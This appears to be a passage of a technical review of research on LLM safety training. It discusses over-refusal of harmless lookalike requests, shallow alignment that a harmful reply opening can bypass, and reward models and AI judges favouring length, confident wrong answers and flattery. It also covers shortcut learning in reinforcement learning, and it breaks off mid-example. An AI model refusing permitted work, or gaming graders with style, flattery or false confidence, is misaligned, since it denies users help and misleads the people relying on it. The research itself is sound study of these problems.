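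Next, Zhao and colleagues took the difference between the average activity for harmful and for harmless requests at the first point, and added it to the activity for a harmless request. The model then tended to refuse. Adding a similar "refusal direction" had the same effect, so this test couldn't show that the two directions meant different things.

To separate harmfulness from refusal, the researchers added a question to each request asking whether the request could cause harm. The possible answers were "Certainly" and "No". For a harmless request, the model normally answered "No". Pushing its activity along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while pushing it along the refusal direction generally left the answer unchanged.

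The first of these results is stronger. "No" is the correct answer for a harmless request, but it also resembles a refusal, so a push towards refusal could produce it regardless of what the model represented about harm. When a reader asked about the online summary of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, one of the researchers confirmed that the "refusal rate" in this test was the rate of "No" answers.

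These results suggest that some over-refusal happens because the model has learned to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones but doesn't always use that distinction when deciding whether to refuse. Harmfulness still has some influence on the decision, since pushing the model along the harmfulness direction caused refusals.

Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, found a related pattern in Llama-2-7B-Chat. In two-dimensional plots of the model's activity, harmful requests and harmless lookalikes were visibly separate at layer 13 but overlapped increasingly in later layers. The plots show only the directions in which activity varies most, so the two kinds of request may still be separate in other directions in those later layers.

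Neither study shows that safety training taught the models about harm. Both examined models that had already had chat training, and their representation of harm may have come from pretraining. Zhao and colleagues leave open whether safety training deepens a model's understanding of harm or mainly teaches it when to refuse. They found that further fine-tuning models to accept harmful requests changed their behaviour a great deal but barely changed their representation of harm.

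### How refusal spreads to harmless requests

Training a model to refuse harmful requests can also make it refuse harmless ones that resemble them. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on 20,000 general examples and 1,000 refusals of harmful requests. As training went on, the models refused more of both the harmful requests and the harmless lookalikes. By the end, two of the models refused more than 90% of harmful requests, and all three refused more than 20% of the lookalikes.

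The effect also appeared briefly for requests with nothing alarming in them. In the smallest model, the probability of refusing to describe how a hurricane forms rose to about 10% in the early and middle parts of training.

Lu and colleagues explain this with the neural tangent kernel. How much a training step on one request affects the model's reply to another depends mainly on the model's error on the training example and the kernel's value for the two requests. They estimated the kernel for the first token of the reply, using 25 requests of each kind. Its value for harmful requests and lookalikes started high and stayed high throughout training.

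Suppose again that the network behind the refusal score registers wording three times as strongly as harm. A training step on the request about killing a business partner adds 3 × pull to the wording weight and 1 × pull to the harm weight. This raises that request's score by 3 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 10 times the pull. It also raises the score of the harmless request about killing a stuck process by 3 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 8 times the pull. The harmless request therefore moves towards refusal 80% as fast as the harmful one, starting with the first step.

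This spill-over can happen without gradient starvation. Starvation begins only after the error has shrunk, whereas spill-over depends on how similarly the network represents the requests and is strongest at the start, when the error is still large. The two can also occur together. Spill-over makes the model refuse the request about the stuck process, and starvation then keeps the harm weight too small to correct the refusal.

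Chen and colleagues found that the gradients from different harmful requests were very similar, and so pushed the weights in much the same direction. They then compared these gradients with those from two versions of each lookalike, one paired with a refusal and the other with the correct, helpful answer. The gradients from harmful requests were more similar to those from the refusal version. Chen and colleagues conclude that training on harmful requests pushes the model towards refusing lookalikes, even when the training data also contain lookalikes with correct answers.

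Part of this similarity probably comes from the replies, because refusals share much of their wording whatever the request. To check this, one could also pair refusals with requests like the one about rye bread. If the resulting gradients were just as similar to those from harmful requests, the measurement would show little about how the model treats lookalikes in particular.

Correct examples may not be enough to stop models from refusing harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned models on 200 harmful requests, 200 ordinary ones and 100 harmless lookalikes with helpful answers. On OR-Bench's hard lookalikes, Llama-2-7B-Chat's compliance rose from 26% to 66%, so it still refused about a third of them. Gemma-7B's compliance fell from 62% to 58%.

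### Use, displacement or starvation?

Kim and Kim's results are strong evidence that the model's refusals depended partly on wording. When they tied the stock sentence to one word, the model became more likely to refuse harmless requests containing that word, which is hard to explain otherwise.

The evidence for displacement is weaker. Kim and Kim's models learned to distinguish harmful requests from lookalikes much better when the replies gave only reasons, even though the harmful requests were the same. The stock sentence therefore kept the models from learning a distinction they could have learned from these requests. But none of these studies trained the same model on requests in which wording and harm are unlinked, which would test displacement directly.

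The better models may also have learned a rule about wording, but a more accurate one. AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct consist mainly of openly harmful requests, so a model that responded to combinations of alarming words instead of single ones could refuse nearly all of them and still answer most harmless lookalikes. Testing this would require harmful requests that sound innocent, like the one about the grandmother's house, but the main comparisons in these studies don't isolate such requests.

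None of the studies measures gradient starvation directly. Lu et al. and Chen et al. measured how similar the gradients from different requests were, but not whether the training signal for harm faded once the model had learned to respond to wording.

One of Kim and Kim's experiments shows that the effect of the stock sentence can occur without starvation. They put a few example conversations, including some refusals, in Llama-3.1-8B's prompt instead of fine-tuning it. The model complied with 52% of the XSTest requests when the refusals had both the stock sentence and reasons, 58% when they had only the stock sentence, and 81% when they had only reasons. This is the same order as after fine-tuning, but the weights never changed, so there was no training signal to starve. Starvation might add to the effect during fine-tuning, but the pretrained model already refuses more harmless requests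 when the example refusals contain the stock sentence.

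## Why does safety training mostly change the first words of a reply?

Safety training mostly changes the opening of a reply because the opening largely determines the rest. A pretrained model can already continue a refusal once it has begun one, so changing the first few words is enough to make the whole reply safe.

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) call this shallow safety alignment in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. The term describes which part of a reply safety training changes. What in the request makes the model refuse is a separate question.

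### Measuring the change at each position

Qi and colleagues compared the pretrained base versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with their safety-trained chat versions. They had another model write a harmful answer to each of 330 harmful instructions. At every token (a word or piece of a word) in these answers, they gave both versions of each model the text so far and compared their predictions for the next token.

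Their measure was the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the sum, over all possible next tokens, of

P(chat) × log(P(chat)/P(base)).

The divergence is zero when the chat and base versions make identical predictions. If the chat version gives a refusing word a probability of 96% and the base version gives it 20%, the divergence is about 1.4, counting all other words as one alternative.

The divergence between the chat and base versions was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer had begun, the chat version continued it much as the base version would have. A model like this is less safe whenever its reply begins with something other than a refusal.

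The comparison doesn't isolate safety training, because chat models also learn to follow instructions and hold a conversation. In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues found a similar decline in divergence for Llama-3.1-8B, from about 1.8 at the start of replies to harmful requests to about 0.5 within 20 tokens. They describe a decline for ordinary instructions too, although the two models in that comparison came from different Llama releases. Chat training in general may therefore explain some of the concentration at the start of replies.

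### Why a few words are enough

The chat version of Llama-2-7B began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" for 96.1% of the harmful instructions, and the chat version of Gemma began with "I am unable" for 96.7%. To see how much these openings matter, Qi and colleagues supplied them to the base models, which had no safety training, and let the models continue. GPT-4 judged how many of the replies were harmful:

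| Opening supplied | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The base models had learned from ordinary text that people who write "I cannot fulfill" rarely go on to fulfil the request. Safety training can therefore make a model look safe by raising the probability of a few opening words.

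Qi and colleagues also explain why the usual methods don't change much beyond the first words. SFT data doesn't include replies that begin to help with a crime and then refuse, because people don't naturally write them. In RLHF, once the model nearly always opens with a refusal, it hardly ever produces a harmful opening that it could learn to recover from.

### Once the harm is settled

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, turns the RLHF part of this explanation into a theorem. The theory assigns each complete reply a harm score between 0 and 1, and training lowers the expected score while a penalty keeps the model close to its base version. Let hₜ be the expected harm given the first t tokens, averaged over all the ways the model might continue. Position t then contributes the following to the gradient of expected harm, averaged over the possible earlier text:

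Cov(hₜ, ∇ log P(token t | earlier tokens)).

The second term, called the score function, is the direction in which moving the weights makes the chosen token more likely. The covariance is large when some tokens lead to much more harm than others, and zero when every possible token leads to the same expected harm.

Suppose a model receives a harmful request and begins with "I cannot" half the time and "Sure" the other half. After "I cannot" it never writes anything harmful. After "Sure" it turns back and refuses 10% of the time, and otherwise gives the harmful answer. The expected harm is then 0 after "I cannot" and 0.9 after "Sure". For a choice between two tokens with probabilities p and 1 − p, the size of the covariance is p(1 − p) times the difference in expected harm. The table multiplies this by how often the model reaches each choice:

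| Choice | Expected harm of each option | Signal at the start | Signal once 99% of replies open with "I cannot" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open with "I cannot" or "Sure" | 0 or 0.9 | 0.225 | 0.0089 |
| After "I cannot": one reason or another | 0 or 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After "Sure": turn back or go on | 0 or 1 | 0.045 | 0.0009 |
| After the harmful answer: one closing phrase or another | 1 or 1 | 0 | 0 |

The two rows of zeros illustrate Young's main result. Young calls the position by which the harm is settled the "harm horizon", and proves that later positions contribute nothing to the gradient. Where the harm is nearly settled, the gradient is small, because it is limited by how much the expected harm still varies at that position.

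The third row matters most in practice, and the zero-gradient theorem doesn't cover it. After writing "Sure", the model can still avoid the harm by turning back and refusing. The training signal to turn back falls fifty-fold because the model now writes "Sure" in only 1% of replies. If the chance of turning back is still 10%, as the last column assumes, the model will go on to give the harmful answer in nine out of ten replies that begin with "Sure".

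Young concludes that shallow alignment is the best solution to the standard objective and that better optimisation or more data wouldn't change this. The conclusion depends on the early words of a reply determining whether it is harmful, which Young assumes but doesn't measure. In a long technical answer, the dangerous detail might come near the end, which would put the harm horizon there too.

A model uses the same weights at every position, so training the opening also alters later words. Young proves that, beyond the harm horizon, these side effects are uncorrelated with harm. The late divergence of 0.5 that Bach and colleagues found could be such a side effect. To find out, researchers would need to measure how far the model's predictions have moved and how likely it is to return to a refusal at each position.

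### Once the base model can finish the refusal

Young's analysis doesn't apply to SFT, because SFT applies a loss to every token of a refusal, whether or not that token affects the harm. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation that covers SFT in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. Autoregressive consistency is their name for a language model's tendency to continue a text the way it began. Its strict form is the assumption that, beyond some position in each training reply, the base model gives the correct next token a probability above 1 − ε, for any small ε.

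Their gradient-concentration theorem builds on this in three steps:

- When one token has a probability close to 1, small changes in the tokens' scores barely alter any of the probabilities.
- If C limits how strongly the weights affect those scores, the gradient of the late probabilities is smaller than C√(2ε), which is 0.14C when ε is 0.01.
- A training step therefore leaves the late predictions almost as confident as before, and the same argument applies to the next step.

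After a fixed number of steps, the predictions for tokens late in the reply are still within a chosen tolerance of the base model's. The proof covers both SFT and DPO.

The theorem also requires a small learning rate, which must be smaller the more steps training takes. In effect, this limits how far the weights can move in total, so part of the result comes from assuming a modest amount of training. Lyu and colleagues also assume that training changes the opening, and prove only that it leaves the later positions unchanged.

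The strict assumption doesn't hold in their measurements. They gave the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B 256 harmful instructions, each with a refusal and a harmful answer. The average probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, then levelled off around 0.5. They present this as evidence for a softer version, since a sentence can usually continue in several acceptable ways.

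The softer version gives much weaker protection. With a tolerance of 0.1, the theorem allows the weights to move about 3.4 times as far when ε is 0.01 as when it is 0.5. A token with a probability of 0.5 still pulls on its own score with half the maximum strength. If a refusal had 5 opening tokens and 100 later ones at that probability, the later tokens would pull with a total strength of about 50, compared with at most 5 for the opening.

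The later words of a refusal have a small effect, probably because their training signals partly cancel rather than because they have none. Nearly every refusal opens with the same words, so the gradients from those words add up, whereas the later words vary with the request.

Bach and colleagues propose instead that gradients weaken with position because later tokens depend on longer chains of earlier text. This explanation is less convincing for SFT, because each position has its own loss and the training program supplies the correct earlier tokens. A transformer can also pass information directly between distant positions, so a longer text doesn't in itself lengthen the gradient's path.

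### Competition between positions

In both explanations, a training signal is weak because something easier has already reduced the error, as in gradient starvation between features. But here the competition is between positions in a reply, not between features of a request such as its wording and harmfulness.

Young's account is the closer parallel to gradient starvation. In the worked example, learning to open with "I cannot" removed most of the training signal for returning to a refusal after "Sure". If the model had been unable to learn that opening, it would have kept practising the recovery, so the opening partly displaced the recovery. In the account of Lyu and colleagues, pretraining has already made the later words of a refusal predictable before safety training begins, so their signal is not removed by anything the model learns during safety training.

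Starvation between features would make the model respond weakly to harm, while competition between positions leaves it without the habit of correcting itself partway through a reply. The divergence could be concentrated at the start whether the model chooses between "I cannot" and "Sure" by looking for alarming words or by assessing the harm.

### Do common words starve important ones?

Shen, Qin and colleagues (2026) use "gradient starvation" to mean competition between common and rare tokens in *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority*. They argue that easy, frequent tokens use up the "optimization budget" of supervised fine-tuning before the model can learn the rare tokens that decide whether an answer is right. They express this as an inequality in which the expected gradient is much larger for an easy token than for a hard one. They support the inequality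 with citations where they state it, not with a measurement.

For a single token, the inequality is probably reversed. A token's pull shrinks as the model becomes more confident in it, just as a whole example's does. By the standard formula in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning* (2025), the pull is 0.01 at 99% confidence. *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (2025) measured gradients across all of a model's weights during reinforcement learning and found that their size was roughly proportional to 1 minus the token's probability, so unlikely tokens dominated the updates.

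Common tokens can still dominate because there are more of them. Take a reply with 99 easy tokens and one hard one, all starting at a probability of 0.5. The easy tokens have a total pull of 49.5 and the hard one has 0.5. Once the easy tokens reach 99%, their total pull falls to about 1, while the hard token's is still 0.5 if the model hasn't learned it. Each token has its own loss, so learning the easy tokens doesn't remove the hard token's error. In gradient starvation between features, both features help to predict the same answer, so learning the easy one removes the error that the other would have learned from.

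Measurements of SFT on long chains of reasoning are also consistent with this. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) found that a small group of high-loss tokens supplied most of the training signal, and many of them were words that mark a turn in the reasoning. In one set of training data, tokens of this kind still had an average loss of 1.53 after training, or a probability of about 22%. Their loss may have stayed high despite the strong training signal because several different words would have been acceptable.

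*TIDE* (2026) uses the same term for a simpler problem in pretraining. A token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model, gets a direct update only when that token appears in the training batch. By the paper's estimate, the rarest tokens get about a millionth of the gradient signal that the most common ones get. The rare tokens' embeddings would lack examples even if the model never learned the common tokens.

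### Training the later positions

If models don't correct themselves because they never see examples of it in training, adding such examples should help. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on 256 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, the refusal came immediately after the request. Otherwise, it came after the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer. They also mixed in ordinary requests with the model's own earlier answers, to keep it helpful.

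Afterwards, the divergence from the base model was much higher at later positions in harmful answers. The model's win rate against an older model on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell only slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. The training used the ordinary cross-entropy loss, so that loss doesn't prevent a model from learning at later positions. The earlier training data probably lacked suitable examples.

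DPO may affect later positions in a reply without special examples, because its preference pairs can include whole harmful replies. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppressed the tokens of 200 unsafe replies. Between positions 20 and 100, the average suppression was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with a version that trained in stages. These results are hard to reconcile with Young's claim that standard objectives can't produce deep alignment, although training could make unsafe words less likely without making the model return to a refusal.

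Young proposes penalising the model when it gives a low probability to words such as "I" or "Sorry" partway through a harmful reply. In the ideal solution, the penalty adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of such words. Adding 3 would raise their probability from 1% to 17%. But the penalty depends only on refusal words, so a model could reduce it without getting better at recognising harm. Young also notes that stopping a reply partway through can be worse than finishing it and adding context.

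### Deeper refusals and better judgement

A model that can refuse at any point in a reply isn't necessarily better at deciding what to refuse. All the recovery examples that Qi and colleagues used began with a harmful request, and the harmless requests came from a general collection of instructions. This design doesn't specifically teach a model the difference between killing a process and killing a person. A model that wrongly refuses the request about the stuck process could also learn to refuse it 50 tokens into a helpful answer.

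A model can also have good judgement even if safety training mostly changes the first words of its replies. If the model represents harm accurately and uses that representation to choose its first word, little else has to change.

Models may also detect that a reply is harmful and still continue it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that internal signs of detecting harm grew stronger as a harmful reply went on. Training on later positions in the reply might therefore improve behaviour by linking refusal to a distinction the model already represents, without making the model better at detecting harm.

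Training a model to assess the request before it answers seems more likely to improve judgement, since the model can then base its decision on what it has written about the request. This would fit Kim and Kim's finding that models over-refused less when the stock sentence came later in the reply. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), a model trained this way differed from its unaligned counterpart throughout the assessment, with the difference peaking near the token that gave the decision and then fading. *SAVeR²* (2026) trained a model to reason about safety and found that it diverged strongly from the base model throughout its replies on safety data, but only a little on general data.

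These curves show where the predictions changed, but not whether the assessments were correct. To test that, researchers could write the opening words of both harmful replies and helpful replies to harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, let the model continue, and check whether it switches to a refusal only in the harmful replies.

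## Do reward models score length and style instead of quality?

Reward models respond to quality, but length and style can outweigh it. RM-Bench, a benchmark of paired replies, tests this by varying which reply has the more attractive length and formatting. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, an open reward model, picks the better reply 89.0% of the time when that reply also has the more attractive style, and 74.7% when the styles match. When the worse reply has the more attractive style, the model picks the better one only 46.6% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026, *Reward Bias Substitution*).

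### How one comparison trains a reward model

Let d be the chosen reply's lead in score over the rejected one. The Bradley-Terry loss is −log σ(d), where σ is the logistic function. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, write its gradient as

(σ(d) − 1) × ∇(score of chosen − score of rejected).

The first factor has size 1/(1 + eᵈ), the same pull as in the two-label refusal task. It shrinks as the lead grows, so gradient starvation can arise here in its original form.

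Suppose someone asks why bread dough has to rest. One reply gives the right reason in 150 words, the other gives a wrong reason in 50, and the annotator chooses the first. Whatever the replies share, such as their topic, cancels out of d. That leaves a difference in quality, which we can set at 1, and a difference in length, set at 2 because the network registers length more strongly. With a weight a on length and b on quality, the lead is 2a + b. As in the refusal example, the weights grow in proportion to these differences, so at a lead of 5, length supplies 4 and quality supplies 1. If the same differences appear in new pairs, the model scores them as follows:

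| New pair | Lead of the better reply | Probability that it is preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Better reply is longer | 4 + 1 = 5 | 99% |
| Replies are equally long | 1 | 73% |
| Better reply is shorter | −4 + 1 = −3 | 5% |

If the two training replies had been equally long, b would have reached 5 in about 152 units of training time. Because their lengths differ, it reaches only 1.3 in that time.

Real preference data are less one-sided. Lamparth and colleagues cite an estimate that always choosing the longer reply reproduces 57% of human choices in Chatbot Arena, where users vote on pairs of chatbot replies. If the choices reflect quality, the formula from Qiu and colleagues, 4p(1 − p), implies that 98% of the training signal remains at p = 0.57. Length alone can therefore cause very little starvation. Several cues together might predict the choices much better, and a large model could also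 memorise the exceptions, which would remove the training signal they provide.

Xie and colleagues found a different reason why subtle differences in quality produce a weak signal. In the reward model's last layer, the gradient is the pull multiplied by the distance between its internal representations of the two replies. This distance is small when, for example, a correct program and an incorrect one differ by a single logical error. Among pairs with nearly the same pull, gradients grew steadily with distance. On RewardBench, another benchmark, reasoning pairs had the smallest distances and the weakest gradients.

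NormBT corrects this weak signal by giving more weight to pairs with small distances, and it improved results on the reasoning category by over 5%. The weak signal is closer to the difference in availability that made length count for 2 and quality for 1 in the bread example. It isn't starvation, because it is weak even when the model ranks the pair wrongly.

### Beyond length

In 2023, Singhal and colleagues found that reward correlated strongly with response length. Lamparth and colleagues give the correlations as 0.72 on WebGPT and 0.55 on Stack, both question-answering datasets. Balancing the training data by length brought both correlations close to −0.1, but the reward model's accuracy on WebGPT fell from 61.5% to 52.6%. Much of its apparent skill had therefore probably come from length.

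The link between score and length seems weaker in newer models. Lamparth and colleagues tested four recent reward models and one older one on replies to general instructions. Among replies to the same prompt, the correlation between score and length ranged from −0.06 to 0.17. These figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, which came from different data and mixed replies to different prompts.

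Other cues now matter at least as much. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) studied length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and flattery of the user. For each cue, a language model rewrote replies to 100 questions to strengthen the cue, then rewrote the results to remove it, so both versions had been rewritten and differed mainly in that cue. The researchers compared the choices of four reward models, all trained on the Skywork preference data, with the majority of three human judgements per pair.

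The reward models disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs for vagueness and jargon, but on only about 15% for list formatting. Disagreement is an imperfect measure of bias, since two judges choosing at random will disagree half the time. A better measure is the difference between how often the models and people preferred the version with the stronger cue, which was 20.5 percentage points on average.

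Expressed confidence also raises scores. Lamparth and colleagues cite experiments in which reward models scored the same reply higher when it ended with a higher numerical confidence. In other experiments they cite, reward models scored a hedged correct answer below a confident wrong one.

The results for agreement with the user are mixed. Bharadwaj and colleagues' reward models preferred flattering replies about as often as people did, but three commercial chatbots acting as judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) preferred them about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Developers who replace human annotators with AI judges could therefore add a bias that human labels would not have.

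### Do raters prefer the cue, or does the model over-weight it?

Raters may like a cue such as length for its own sake, in which case the reward model has learned their actual preference, and the fix is different labels or instructions to raters. If the cue only accompanies quality in the data, the model may give it more weight than raters do, which is shortcut learning.

Ordinary preference data can't separate the two, but Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment can, because people judged pairs of replies that differed mainly in the cue. The model seems to have learned its preference for lists from raters. When only one reply in a training pair was structured as a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time, and people also preferred lists in the experiment's pairs.

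Jargon looks more like a cue that the model over-weighted. The original annotators chose the reply with jargon 54.4% of the time when the other had none. In new pairs that isolated jargon, people liked it less, while the reward models strongly favoured it. Across all five cues, the average correlation between the cue and the preferred reply was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model. The people who judged the new pairs weren't the original annotators, so differences in taste may explain part of the gap.

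Raters seem to teach models to favour agreement and confidence. Lamparth and colleagues cite evidence that matching the user's beliefs is among the best predictors of human preference, and that raters are biased against expressions of uncertainty. Raters also miss more factual errors in assertive text.

Adding an artificial cue after the raters have chosen rules out the first explanation. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) added "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the chosen replies and 20% of the rejected ones in a dialogue dataset. In the test data, each reply had a 30% chance of starting with the phrase. A standard reward model was right on 59.2% of the test pairs, compared with 70.6% for one trained and tested without the phrase.

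Some of this drop looks like displacement. If the phrase was assigned independently to each reply, 42% of the test pairs had it in exactly one reply. Even if the model only guessed on those pairs, its accuracy on the rest would have been about 66%, still below 70.6%. The phrase couldn't directly mislead the model on the rest, so the model had probably learned less about quality. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the researchers had also fine-tuned the underlying language model to use the phrase.

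Starvation is also more plausible here than with natural differences in length. When only one reply in a training pair had the phrase, that reply was chosen 94% of the time. A model that had learned to rely on the phrase would, by the same formula as before, get only 22% of the normal signal about quality from those pairs.

The theory in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) assumes that each rater's score depends on a subset of hidden features. If raters' tastes vary enough, an algorithm can recover the features they all use. But if every rater favours the same irrelevant cue, nothing in the data distinguishes that cue from a genuine reason for preferring a reply, and collecting more judgements from the same kind of rater wouldn't help.

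### Penalising length can make a chatbot overconfident

Developers often respond to a known bias by subtracting a penalty for it from the reward. Lamparth and colleagues use the term "reward bias substitution" for cases where this makes training favour a different, correlated cue instead.

They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several replies to each prompt and makes the ones that score above their group's average more likely. The reward was the score from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B minus λ × (number of tokens)/100. They did four 600-step training runs at each value of λ (0, 4 and 8). Then they tested the models on multiple-choice questions (MMLU) and open-ended factual questions (TriviaQA), and asked them to state their confidence in each TriviaQA answer.

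| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean reply length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Mean stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| AUC of confidence as a sign of correctness | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

The length penalty shortened replies and left multiple-choice accuracy unchanged, but the model gave more wrong answers to open questions while stating slightly higher confidence. Ordinary RLHF, without the penalty, barely changed accuracy or confidence, so it doesn't explain the result. Lamparth and colleagues propose that a length penalty discourages hedging because hedging takes extra words, and that the reward model already scores confident replies higher.

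The evidence that training did harm is stronger than the evidence for how it did so. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 24 to 43 percentage points, but 15 of those 19 points came from lower accuracy and only 4 from higher confidence. Lamparth and colleagues didn't measure whether the reward model's scores depended more on confidence after the penalty, so training may have damaged factual answers in some other way. The size of the damage is also uncertain, since the 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy at the highest penalty is 29% to 52%. There was no significant change in whether the model abandoned its answers when the user objected.

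### Why ordinary audits miss the substitution

An ordinary audit measures the corrected reward model's accuracy, or the correlation between its scores and reply length, on a fixed set of replies. Training then changes the replies the chatbot writes, and the correction may work differently on the new ones.

Lamparth and colleagues prove this with a simple model in which the reward is the sum of a reply's length, confidence and quality, and the correction removes length from the sum. The starting chatbot's replies follow a normal distribution, and β is the strength of the penalty for drifting away from it. Compared with training on the uncorrected reward, the correction changes

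- average confidence by −(covariance of length and confidence)/β
- average quality by −(covariance of length and quality)/β.

The covariances are calculated over the starting chatbot's own replies. If β is 1 and the chatbot's longer replies tend to be less confident (a covariance of −0.5) but better (0.5), the correction raises confidence by 0.5 and lowers quality by 0.5. If another chatbot's longer replies tend to be worse (−0.5) and its confidence is unrelated to length, the same correction raises quality by 0.5 and leaves confidence unchanged. The audit collection is identical in both cases, so no measurement on it can distinguish the two cases, even one that uses the true quality of every reply.

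The proof requires the audit replies to come from a different distribution than the starting chatbot's. If they come from that chatbot and β is known, an auditor can reweight them to predict the effect of training. The prediction becomes unreliable when training produces replies that the chatbot rarely wrote before.

A published correction that estimates how scores vary with length and subtracts that part shows a related problem. Across the five reward models, it reduced the average strength of the overall correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037, which would count as a success in an audit. But a chatbot's training compares replies to the same prompt, and among those the average strength rose from 0.103 to 0.116. For one reward model, the correlation changed from 0.09 to −0.23, so longer replies went from scoring slightly higher to scoring lower.

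Another correction removes a direction associated with length from the reward model's internal representation. It weakened the correlation within prompts for all five models and improved the selected replies for four, so correcting a single bias can work. To check whether a correction has worked, Lamparth and colleagues recommend optimising replies against the reward model before and after the correction, then comparing their quality and tracking other cues such as confidence and flattery. None of the 30 published mitigation studies they surveyed reported all of this evidence.

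### What the remedies must know in advance

Bharadwaj and colleagues add training pairs in which the rejected reply has been rewritten to contain an unwanted cue. Three other remedies change how the reward model learns from its existing pairs.

*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses rules to neutralise surface features of the chosen reply, such as its formatting or tone. If this greatly changes the model's preference, the pair gets less weight in training.

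In *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025) aim for invariance, where the score stays the same when a cue changes. Their method, PRISM, measures each listed cue and penalises any correlation between it and the reward.

Causal-representation methods try to separate relevant features from irrelevant ones inside the model. Yang and colleagues' CausalRM splits the internal representation into two parts, uses only one to compute the reward, and trains the other to contain nothing that predicts the raters' choices. CARD, by Ng and colleagues, instead looks for features that are statistically independent of a measured cue.

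| Remedy | What it must know | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Added pairs (Bharadwaj and colleagues) | The cue and how to write it into a reply | Average gap from people's preference rates fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points |
| DynaCF | Which surface features to neutralise, with rules for doing so | Accuracy on RM-Bench's hard pairs rose from 41.3% to 50.0% (Qwen3-4B) and from 49.8% to 54.4% (Qwen3-8B) |
| PRISM | A list of cues and a way to measure each | 71.0% on RM-Bench overall, 46.9% on hard pairs |
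| CausalRM | No named cue | The planted phrase lowered accuracy by 1.7 points, against 11.4 for a standard model |
| CARD | A measure of the cue or, in theory, raters with varied tastes | Worst-case accuracy with planted agreement was 63%, against 47% for a standard model |

DynaCF improved on ordinary training on hard pairs, where the worse reply has the better style, with almost no loss on easy pairs. But it only raised the smaller model's accuracy on hard pairs to chance. When Liu and colleagues calculated the weights once, before training, accuracy on hard pairs fell to 38.5%. They suggest that the model hadn't yet formed the reliance that the weights were meant to detect.

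PRISM's scores had almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy on RM-Bench, but its accuracy was 90.6% on easy pairs and 46.9% on hard ones. Formatting wasn't among the cues it penalised, which may explain why style still mattered so much. Those cues did include helpfulness, as rated by GPT-4o, so the penalty could also discourage the model from rewarding helpfulness, which developers want.

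CausalRM has the advantage of not needing a list of cues, but it's unclear from its training objective how it distinguishes a cue from quality. Both predict the raters' choices, so both could end up in the part that computes the reward. CausalRM resisted the planted phrase, and a separate test found little sensitivity to length in mathematical answers, but a cue that predicts the choices more reliably might still affect the reward.

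CARD has a clearer theoretical basis, but in their text experiments Ng and colleagues tested it only with a measured cue and on small, older models (BERT and GPT-2). *Patterning in Practice* (2026) avoids naming cues in another way. It estimates how giving each training pair more weight would change the loss on each part of RM-Bench, then reweights the pairs to reduce the bias. This requires a benchmark that already separates style from quality.

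Correcting for one cue can also go too far. The training pairs that Bharadwaj and colleagues added reduced the reward models' disagreement with people about vagueness by 22.8 percentage points, but increased their disagreement about list formatting from 12.6% to 17.3%. Before the correction, the models had scored lists about as favourably as people did, so there was little bias to remove.

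## What happens to shortcuts during reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning strengthens a shortcut as long as replies that use it earn more reward than the model's other replies. Once every reply earns the same reward, training stops correcting the shortcut, even if it gives wrong answers elsewhere. A shortcut that works in every training task, such as figuring out what the grader rewards, is harder to remove than a reaction to particular words.

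### How a group of replies produces a training signal

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Lamparth and colleagues used in their length experiments, compares several replies to the same prompt instead of copying a target reply. A grader gives each reply a reward, and the algorithm converts it into an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average)/group standard deviation.

Training makes a reply's tokens more likely if the reply's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. A cap on each update and a penalty for drifting from the starting model keep the changes small.

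Suppose the prompt is the request about killing a business partner, and a refusal earns 1 while an answer earns 0. With four replies, the advantages are:

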